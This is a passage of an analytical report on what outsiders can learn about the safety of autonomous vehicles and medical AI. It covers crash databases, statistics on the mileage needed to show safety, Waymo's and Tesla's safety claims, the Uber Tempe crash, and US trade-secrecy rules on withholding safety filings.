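If the robot injures a patient, the software may have proposed a bad boundary, the surgeon may have approved one that was obviously wrong, or the jet may have strayed from a good plan. A reader of MAUDE can tell which happened only if whoever filed the report investigated the cause and recorded it. The database is more useful for finding faults that people in the operating theatre can see. Researchers found 10,624 reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including cases in which burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients.

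On 24 September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on applications for surgical robots. The same day, it announced a workshop on how to weigh the benefits and risks of medical robots that can act autonomously or be operated remotely.

### Europe's public record

A European patient would probably find much less about a tool like Aidoc's. Independent bodies assess most medical AI before sale, but EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in Class III, the highest risk class. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that most medical AI falls outside these groups. Image-reading software is usually in a middle class, so its manufacturer doesn't have to publish its test results. (EU courts have upheld the release of clinical reports on medicines, but those reports were in the files of a public agency.)

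The public summaries belong in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. In 2023 its entries showed whether a device was software but not whether it used AI, so nobody could use it to compile a list like the FDA's. Four of EUDAMED's six modules became mandatory in May 2026, including the one for registering devices. The module for reporting serious incidents did not, so Europe still has no counterpart to MAUDE that the public can search. The AI Act's public database won't fill the gap either, because it excludes medical devices.

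Outsiders in Europe depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a review of 100 AI products on the European market that found peer-reviewed evidence of performance for only 36.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documents for 14 imaging products for their coverage of intended use, development, ethics, testing and limits. The documents specified the software's inputs and outputs for all 14 products, but summarised the method for only seven and disclosed the source of the training data for five. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, and the four products without a scientific publication scored lowest.

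## What architecture and test results tell an outsider about safety

Aidoc's public summary for its scan-reading software is mostly test results, with one line about the network, while Tesla's talks and Waymo's blog posts are mostly about the network. An outsider judging safety can work out from the design how a system might fail, but needs test results to find out how often it does.

### What an outsider can infer from the design

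A city official who learns that a robotaxi company uses cameras but no radar or lidar knows to ask about fog, low sun and dirty lenses, but still doesn't know how often the cars crash. NHTSA followed similar reasoning with Tesla, which began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. Its investigators examined the limits of camera-only perception and the software that detects when camera visibility is poor. Tesla started work on an update to that software in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Reuters (2026), NHTSA is investigating at least nine incidents in which FSD failed in conditions such as fog or sun glare.

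The design also affects how much a safety check helps. If a planner misses one hazard in 10,000, a checker misses one in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one hazard in a million. But if the checker relies on the planner's list of objects, it can't react to a pedestrian who isn't on the list. If all the planner's misses are of this kind, the combined rate stays at one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A company could advertise a "separate safety layer" in either case, so an outsider needs to know which sensors and software the two parts share.

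An outsider who knows which machines use the same model can tell which ones could fail together. Waymo's faulty 2025 release affected 3,067 cars, whereas one human driver who misjudges a school bus doesn't make other drivers do the same. Suppliers such as Wayve and Mobileye sell to carmakers, so cars from different brands could contain the same network. If the public knew which ones did, a crash in one brand would be a reason to examine the others, much as the second 737 MAX crash led people to look again at the function involved in the first.

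### Why the model type is not enough

Two systems of the same type can perform very differently. Figure's Helix 2.5 did far worse at household chores when the same network had no pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. Former Tesla employees also described large changes in how many miles FSD drove between interventions. Two screens in a Utah office displayed the figure, which one employee told Reuters "would go up and down like the stock market". Tesla had already switched to an end-to-end network, so the architecture label stayed the same throughout.

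The label can also omit an added safety check. SafetyNet could fairly have been called a "learned planner" with or without the rule-based layer that prevented most of its collisions.

A rider who learns only that a car is "modular" or "end-to-end" can't tell whether it is safe. Safety may depend on much smaller design choices, as it did in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

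On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and a safety operator was in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
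|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

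The software used an object's past positions to predict its path, but discarded them every time it reclassified the object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The woman was walking across the road, but the software lost the history of her movement each time it reclassified her.

Uber had also built in a one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The software suppressed braking for that second if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Meanwhile, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software didn't alert them during the delay. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits when the second ended, the software sounded an alarm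 and began to slow the car gradually, but did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Within Uber's limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car would have covered about 26 metres. It would have needed another 16 metres to stop. To stop in time, it had to start braking about 42 metres away, or 2.1 seconds before impact. Its sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at any time in the next 3.5 seconds could have saved her.

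Uber's system had no backup because it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car missed the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

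The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber's crash record did not reveal these faults. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber car. In two more, a pedestrian had vandalised a stationary car. Of the last two, one involved a bent bollard, and in the other the operator hit a parked car while steering away from an oncoming vehicle. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

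Describing Uber's car as "a modular system with lidar, radar and cameras" wouldn't have warned anyone of the fatal accident in Tempe. But an engineer who knew that the software erased an object's history whenever it reclassified the object could have predicted trouble with anything hard to classify, such as a person pushing a bicycle. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a system safety mailing list, points out that such software can't follow a rule to avoid any object on a collision course, whatever it is. Outsiders could have understood the braking problem if told only that Volvo's emergency braking was off and Uber's waited a second before acting. Uber's other Volvos used the same system, so the warning would have applied to them too.

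### How much driving it takes to show that a car is safe

Test results can show how often a system fails, but the worst failures are rare. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and assume that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set that probability to 5%:

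e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three: after n miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

The US has recently had between 1.1 and 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need roughly 250 to 275 million miles without a death to bring its upper limit down to that level. Even then, it would only have shown that it is probably no worse than average. (The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a rough yardstick for a city fleet.)

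Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. This death counts even though the Waymo wasn't moving, so the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs to drive around 400 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

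Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European approval, reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests of how FSD handled features such as traffic lights and roundabouts. The same rule puts the upper limit on the rate at one event per 77,000 tests. If a trip across a city includes 20 such features, this record is still compatible with a safety-critical event about every 3,800 trips.

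Crashes are more common than deaths, but telling two systems apart still takes a lot of driving. Suppose one system has 2 crashes per million miles and another has 3, and each drives n million miles. The standard error of the difference between their measured rates, which is its typical variation by chance, is √((2 + 3)/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the power:

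n = 2.8² × (2 + 3) / (3 − 2)² ≈ 39

Each system therefore needs about 39 million miles, over which the first would have about 78 crashes and the second about 118. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that Tesla's driverless robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026. Over that distance, the first system would be expected to have about four crashes and the second about six.

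All these calculations assume that the crash rate stays constant. A software update can change the rate for an entire fleet overnight, so miles driven with last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's.

### Why researchers can't compare architectures by crash rate

Waymo's cars and Tesla's customers have driven more than enough miles for some comparisons, but no public dataset records which kind of model was driving. A researcher can't calculate a crash rate for end-to-end models from the federal crash reports, because they give neither the number of crashes in cars that use these models nor the number of miles those cars drove.

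Even the record of who was driving can mislead. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator had control. Tesla reported all five as "verified engaged", and in two it didn't mark a remote operator in the driver field, so only the narratives revealed the operator's role. A researcher who counted crashes from the data fields would attribute to the network crashes that happened while a person was driving.

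Adding the model type to the federal form would fix part of the problem. But so few companies run large fleets that researchers would struggle to separate the effect of a design from everything else about the company that uses it. Waymo and Tesla differ in their sensors, the places where their cars drive, and whether a human supervises. Researchers could learn more from one company that changed its design while its customers kept driving the same cars on the same roads. Tesla did roughly this when it replaced its modular software with an end-to-end network, but outsiders can't compare the two designs because they don't know which version was running in each crash or how far each version drove.

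### Waymo's figures

Outsiders can compare a company's overall crash record with that of human drivers. Waymo publishes such a comparison for five urban areas. The table gives crashes per million miles through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
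| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts the crashes it reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic data in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo adjusts these figures to give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. Anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes and repeat the calculation.

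Waymo counts how often each of its cars crashes, so for a fair comparison it has to count how often each human driver crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Using the first rate would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This makes Waymo look slightly better, but without the adjustment its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The result for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

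Some outside evidence supports these figures. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. The reduction was 90% compared with people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's methods, although its own researchers led that work. David Zuby, chief research officer of IIHS, praised Waymo for publishing its crash and mileage data, but his praise is not a check of the results.

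Critics have mostly objected to what the figures leave out. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes in autumn 2026. To match police data, Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo braked suddenly and two vehicles behind it collided with each other, the crash wouldn't count.

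Waymo's crash comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data it uses are annual averages. It also combines results from all software releases, so an outsider can't tell whether the current one is better or worse than the last. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is right for estimating how Waymo changes the number of injuries in a city, but not for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, careful friend. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate for them.

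The breakdown by type of crash is more useful than the overall result for finding weaknesses. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 12 crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 241. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 34 and 57, a much smaller improvement. Other drivers may be following too closely, or Waymo's cars may be braking unexpectedly. An outsider would have to read the crash narratives to begin to find out why.

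None of these gaps seems large enough to explain an 82% reduction. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the surface streets where they operate. But a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't add to the crash rate, so an outsider couldn't have discovered Waymo's school bus fault from these figures.

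### Tesla's figures

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Tesla later claimed it was about seven times safer, or had 85% fewer crashes. In May 2026 Reuters asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing. Tesla didn't answer Reuters's detailed questions, but it explains some of its choices on its website.

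The largest error was comparing different types of crash. Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many crashes leave a car undriveable without setting off an airbag, so the national count included many milder crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation using only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Tesla says it chose the tow-away database because it matches the severity of the crashes Tesla tracks better than other federal sources do. But the same database records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have limited the national count to airbag crashes too.

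Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years against 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla's best answer is to compare Teslas with other Teslas, which it calls the most direct comparison. In Tesla's evidence for European regulators, cars using FSD in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This advantage of 1.7 to 3.2 times is much smaller than the one Tesla advertises.

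Road type also distorted the original claim. Tesla had included miles driven with Autopilot, which is intended for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. It removed those miles in November 2025. Its separate US averages for highways and other roads are still partly guesswork. The federal data have no matching breakdown, so Tesla took the ratio between the two from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the whole country.

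Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes Tesla as saying that five seconds covers the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. He lists the five-second cutoff among the features of a Tesla report that he thinks overstates the company's advantage. Tesla also leaves out injuries and deaths. According to The Verge, Tesla says that drivers report injuries inconsistently and that privacy laws keep it from getting health information. Koopman replies that Tesla could at least estimate the deaths by counting lawsuits.

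Even if Tesla corrected all of this, its figures would have a more basic problem. They describe a human and a computer driving together, and the human decides when to switch the computer on. If drivers turn FSD off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges in its European evidence that it can't control for weather, traffic or time of day across its fleet, and that its comparisons are "not … causal estimates from a randomized experiment". That is a fair description of the data, and it is hard to reconcile with Tesla's claim to shareholders that FSD is ten times safer.

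The European figures also depend heavily on a few crashes. EVwire, a trade newsletter, reports that cars using FSD had 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres, against 627 in 1,295.7 million for manually driven Teslas. Tesla presents this as 4.1 times safer. But the FSD cars did 64% of their driving on highways, compared with 45% for the manually driven cars. Over the same distance and mix of roads as the FSD cars, the manually driven cars would have had about 41 collisions, which reduces the ratio to 3.4. With only 12 FSD collisions to go on, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 2 and 6.5.

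Tesla claims that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year in the United States. The estimate assumes that every vehicle in the country, including motorcycles and freight trucks, is replaced with a Tesla that is seven times safer. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that a Tesla manager sent this claim and the sevenfold figure to Swedish regulators in April 2026. The Swedish regulators said they look beyond headline figures. A Greek regulator, however, cited data from "the other side of the Atlantic" to support approval, and the transport ministry wouldn't say whether the data were Tesla's.

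In a letter published in June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They want companies to disclose mileage, fleet size, road types, operating conditions, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also want reports of incidents without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. These changes would let outsiders check a figure like "seven times safer" and reveal some faults before anyone got hurt. But the senators' list doesn't include the kind of model a system uses, so researchers still couldn't compare architectures.

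### Which disclosures are worth most

Test methods and results are the most informative about safety of the seven items in the grid at the start, if they include mileage and the rules for counting crashes. Waymo advertises 82% fewer airbag crashes, and Tesla advertises 85% fewer crashes. An outsider who saw only those numbers would rank Tesla slightly ahead, but would need the methods to learn that Waymo's claim is far better supported.

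Independent safety checks come next, because they limit the damage when the main model makes an error that nobody tested for. In Tempe they were also the easiest part of the design to explain. An outsider learns almost nothing from the software version alone, but without it nobody can connect a test result or a description of a safety check to a particular car.

A system's sensor inputs are easy to disclose and suggest specific conditions to test. The model type is less useful by itself, but it can show whether fleets share a model and whether investigators will have any intermediate outputs to read after a crash. A summary of the training data could show that it included no snow, but only a test can show how badly the car drives in snow. A skilled researcher could learn more from the weights and code than from any of these, by running new tests without the company's help, as people already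 do with openpilot. A rider could do very little with the weights and would learn more from a page of honest test results.

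## Trade secrecy: the law and the arguments

A competitor could copy much less from a page of test results than from a network's weights, but this difference matters little under US secrecy law. When a company asks NHTSA to withhold a document, the main legal question is whether the company normally keeps that kind of information private.

### How a company makes a confidentiality claim

A company that wants to keep part of a filing confidential must follow Part 512 of NHTSA's regulations (eCFR, *Confidential Business Information*, 2003). It sends NHTSA's Chief Counsel one complete copy and one with the confidential parts removed. It must also justify the claim, for example by describing the harm that publication would do, and state how long the information should stay secret. A company official certifies, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the information has never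 become available outside the company, apart from any exceptions they list.

NHTSA then keeps the material secret until the Chief Counsel rules on the claim. If someone has requested the material under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, the Chief Counsel has 20 working days to decide, with possible extensions. If nobody has requested it, the only deadline is "a reasonable period of time". A weak claim can therefore keep a crash narrative secret for as long as nobody requests it and the Chief Counsel hasn't ruled.

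If NHTSA denies a company's request for confidentiality, the company has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration, and the material stays secret while the request is pending. After a second refusal, NHTSA normally waits another 20 working days before publishing, which gives the company time to go to court.

NHTSA presumes that publishing only a few kinds of information would be harmful: blueprints that a rival would need to manufacture something, plans for future models (until they go on sale), and future production figures. A separate list covers data that manufacturers submit as early warning of defects, including customer complaints. Neither list mentions the kind of AI model in a car or the facts of a crash. In *Pub. Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Mfrs. Ass'n* (2008, FindLaw), a federal appeals court refused to treat all the early-warning data as exempt from FOIA, so NHTSA has to justify secrecy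 for each category.

### From competitive harm to customary privacy

FOIA has nine exemptions. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that is confidential.

"Trade secret" has a narrow meaning here. In a court opinion, Edwards (2001) recounts that NHTSA asked nine airbag manufacturers and importers about their systems in December 1997. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, requested the answers, and NHTSA withheld some of them. The court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they describe the finished product and don't reveal how a company makes it. By the same reasoning, a description such as "an end-to-end network with a rule-based monitor" is probably not a trade secret, and neither are the results of a braking test, but a recipe for training the network might be.

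The airbag makers could still argue that their answers were confidential commercial information, a much broader category than trade secrets. After the ruling, the two sides settled and NHTSA agreed to release several kinds of information, according to Public Citizen's *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA (I)*.

From 1974, courts deciding whether the government could withhold a company's information usually asked whether publishing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get information in future. In 1992 an appeals court limited this test to information that companies had to submit. The government could withhold information submitted voluntarily if the company didn't customarily publish it.

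In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court replaced the competitive-harm test. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. After a trial, a judge found the predicted harm to the stores speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not pursue an appeal, but a grocery trade group did and won six to three in June 2019 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*).

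The majority gave "confidential" its dictionary meaning of private or secret. Commercial information qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court didn't decide whether that assurance is always necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to consider both conditions and to stop applying the competitive-harm test. Part 512 still contained that test in July 2026, but it also accepts any other ground that FOIA recognises.

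Under the old test, Tesla would have had to explain how a competitor could benefit from reading an account of why a Model 3 left the road in Clute at 104 mph. Now it can point out that it nearly always redacts such narratives and that NHTSA has allowed this. The Department of Justice advises that an agency's long history of withholding information can count as an implied assurance of confidentiality, so each narrative NHTSA withholds makes later confidentiality claims easier to defend.

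An agency can break this circle by announcing in advance that it will publish certain information. What a company submits after that notice is not confidential under Exemption 4. NHTSA's crash form lets companies claim confidentiality for only three answers, so the speed of the car in the Clute crash is public.

A requester can also argue that the facts of a crash are not commercial information. A Department of Justice guide describes a 1998 case in which a court refused to treat information about medical emergencies on airliners as commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur during flights. Another court held that damage to a company's reputation doesn't make information commercial. But an appeals court treated safety reports on nuclear plants as commercial because their release could affect the plants' business. A court could rule either way on a crash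 narrative. A passenger's heart attack has nothing to do with the airline's product, whereas a robotaxi that hits a pole was using the company's software at the time.

Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtains from someone outside the federal government. A court found that it did not cover the results of hearing aid tests conducted by a federal agency's own staff. If NHTSA tested a robotaxi on its own track, the company would likewise have trouble using Exemption 4 to keep the results secret. In the Flyers Rights case on the 737 MAX, however, the courts let the FAA withhold its own comments on Boeing's documents because readers could have worked out Boeing's information from them.

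### The foreseeable-harm rule and the safety exception

In 2016, Congress barred agencies from withholding a record unless they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law prohibits release. This rule did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the request predated it. The Reporters Committee (2019), a press freedom group, argued in a court brief that the rule is a separate requirement that the Supreme Court had not interpreted.

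The rule's effect depends on which interest Exemption 4 protects. If it protects secrecy itself, every release causes harm and the rule adds nothing. A federal judge in California took roughly this view in a 2019 case discussed in Cause of Action Institute's *Recent FOIA Exemption 4 Decision Highlights Problems with SCOTUS's Holding*. If the exemption protects the company's business, the agency has to explain how release would damage that business, which restores much of the old test. The federal appeals court in New York took this view in *Seife v. FDA* in 2022.

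Outsiders can lose even under the second view. In *Seife*, the court let the FDA withhold parts of the clinical data on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In August 2026 a judge let the Department of Agriculture withhold Tyson Foods' method for measuring the climate impact of its beef, after finding that competitive harm was foreseeable (LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026)). The case for secrecy is much stronger for an accounting method that a competitor could adopt than for the time and place of a collision.

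The Trade Secrets Act further discourages release, because federal employees who reveal companies' confidential information without legal authority can lose their jobs and go to prison. Agencies can also argue that the Act "prohibits" release, which would make the 2016 rule irrelevant.

Vehicle law allows NHTSA to publish companies' confidential information in some cases. Section 30167 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of information by the Secretary of Transportation*, lets the Secretary release such information when necessary to carry out the vehicle safety law, whose purpose is to reduce traffic accidents, deaths and injuries. The Secretary must also disclose information about a defect if it will help with a recall, subject to the same limits on confidential information. Under Part 512, NHTSA can use these powers even after it has accepted a confidentiality claim, but it normally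 gives the company at least 20 working days' notice and a chance to comment.

In June 2025 NHTSA told reporters that federal law "restricts" its ability to release what companies label confidential (Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025)). In May 2026 it went further and told state governments that the law forbids sharing such information with them. The law does restrict release, but it has an exception for safety. The Secretary could try to publish a narrative under section 30167 if, for example, drivers needed to know that a system stops without warning in live traffic lanes. The company could then sue, and the Secretary would have to defend the decision that publication was "necessary".

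### What Tesla's letters claim

Tesla has often asked NHTSA to withhold everything it submits. In October 2021, as InsideEVs reported, it claimed confidentiality for its whole response in an Autopilot investigation. It did the same in June 2025 with its answers about the Austin robotaxis. That August, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded another such claim in the investigation of FSD in poor visibility and stated that "no public version of the response is available". The notice cites section 30167, which also contains the safety exception.

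The letters that accompany these claims are public. In November 2025 Tesla answered questions in NHTSA's audit of its late crash reports. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) argued that publishing the marked material would reveal how its software and vehicle technology work, what data its cars capture and how they transmit it, and how Tesla finds and investigates incidents. Tesla said competitors could use this to improve their own products and investigations, and "nefarious actors" could use it to "smear Tesla's brand for the sake of notoriety". The submission also contained full vehicle identification numbers, which could identify people. Tesla asked for secrecy "in perpetuity".

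Some of Tesla's argument is reasonable. A list of every signal that a Tesla records before a crash could help a rival design its own data system, and vehicle owners have a right to privacy. But Tesla gave vehicle identification numbers as a further reason to keep the submission confidential "in entirety", when an agency can remove those numbers and publish the rest of the page. NHTSA already removes part of the number from its crash data.

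The table applies each claimed harm to three kinds of information that outsiders want.

| Harm Tesla claims | Model type | Facts of a crash | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals how the software works and what it can do | Weak for a one-line description; strong for a full design | Weak for speed, place and movements | Partly applies, since tests measure what the software can do |
| Reveals what data the cars record and send | Does not apply | Applies only to details of the logs | Applies only to details of the logs |
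| Reveals how Tesla investigates incidents | Does not apply | Applies to internal analysis, not to the event | Applies to unpublished methods |
| Lets others smear the brand | Weak | Applies, but courts have rejected reputation alone as a commercial interest | Applies, with the same problem |
| Identifies people | Does not apply | Applies to a few details that NHTSA can remove | Rarely applies |

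Tesla can also hardly claim that the model type is secret, because its head of AI has described the end-to-end network, including its inputs and outputs, in public posts on X. It has a stronger claim to secrecy over which version was in a particular car on a particular day, because it usually doesn't disclose that.

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a March letter, concerns NHTSA's questions about eight crashes reported under the Standing General Order. Tesla warns that its submission reveals the software's capability, data transmission and Tesla's "internal investigative processes", the same wording it had used in December for 22 other reports. The answers may well have included video and data logs, which would reveal more than a short account of a collision.

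Tesla made nearly the same case that December in an investigation of door handles that stopped working. This time Tesla wrote that its submission "may" reveal how its software works and "may also include" information about a new feature, which leaves unclear whether its lawyer had checked (Tesla). Under Part 512, general assertions may not be enough to support a claim. Such standard wording makes it hard to tell a valuable secret from a routine fact.

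In May 2026 Tesla dropped its confidentiality claims on its robotaxi crash narratives, and it probably couldn't make them secret again. Judge Urbina held that an old aircraft's design files stopped being secret once the manufacturer authorised their release, and that withdrawing the permission didn't restore their secrecy. The ruling wouldn't automatically cover narratives of crashes in customers' cars, which Tesla still redacts. But someone requesting them could cite the May release as evidence that Tesla doesn't always treat crash narratives as private.

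### The Cybercab filing

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In its announcement, NHTSA said it was rewriting several standards to suit automated vehicles but that the existing ones remained in force.

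A week later the agency issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. The maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully was $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). NHTSA asked which standards Tesla thought did not apply to a car without a human driver. It also asked about the brake standard, which requires a foot control, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car.

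Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Its public answer to all 21 requests was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported this a week later. Under Part 512, the answers stay secret unless the Chief Counsel rejects Tesla's confidentiality claim or NHTSA applies one of the rule's exceptions.

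Parts of the file, such as engineering drawings or the design of the braking system, may deserve protection. Tesla's position on which standards are inapplicable is much harder to justify keeping secret, because it is a legal argument and anyone who opens the door can see that the pedal is missing. The argument has some commercial value, since a competitor with a similar car might benefit if it succeeds. But when Nuro and General Motors asked for exemptions for vehicles without ordinary controls, NHTSA published their petitions for public comment. Tesla chose to certify the car itself, so the public had no chance to comment.

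Nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla can assess whether the certification was lawful, and riders are already using the car. NHTSA can still detect a false certification without publishing the answers. But if it accepts the certification, outsiders will need to know its reasons to judge whether the agency was right.

### Waymo's suit against the California DMV

Waymo has also gone to court to keep safety information from the public. Someone had asked California's DMV for Waymo's application to deploy its cars, under the state's public records law. The DMV let Waymo black out parts of the documents before releasing them. When the requester objected, the DMV told Waymo it would need a court order to keep those parts secret.

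Waymo sued the California DMV in January 2022 to block publication of passages about how its cars handle certain emergencies, when a car hands control to a human, when staff support the fleet, and how the company deals with disengagements and collisions. Waymo argued that publication would help its competitors and discourage companies from investing in automated vehicles in California. In February a judge in Sacramento granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret.

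Waymo's emergency procedures are closer to a real trade secret than a crash narrative is. Waymo developed them over years of testing, and a new competitor could adopt them directly. They would also be valuable to a fire chief who wants to know what a driverless car will do at a burning building. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage but fought to keep these procedures private, whereas Tesla has tried to keep both crash details and technical answers from the public. Neither company left the decision about what the public could read to the regulator alone.

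### Copying and the incentive to invest

Suppose a company spends five years and billions of dollars testing a dozen designs, and one of them works. A competitor that learns which design worked can skip the other eleven. Even a short description could be valuable, because knowing that an approach works may save more money than knowing exactly how to build it. Patents offer limited protection, since the company has to publish the invention and may never discover that a rival's sealed computer uses it.

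Detailed designs can be worth a lot. In 2017 Waymo accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of taking about 14,000 files, many of them about lidar, before he started a company that Uber bought. Uber settled the following year with shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. But the case was about engineering files, and nobody could have reconstructed a lidar circuit board from a statement that Waymo's cars use lidar.

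Waymo, Tesla and XPeng have all published outlines of their models, presumably because they thought attracting engineers, customers and investors was worth the risk. This suggests that publishing a general description does developers little harm. But these companies chose when to publish and what to leave out. A rule could force a company to reveal a new design a year before it wanted to, so their choice to publish doesn't prove that compulsory disclosure would be harmless.

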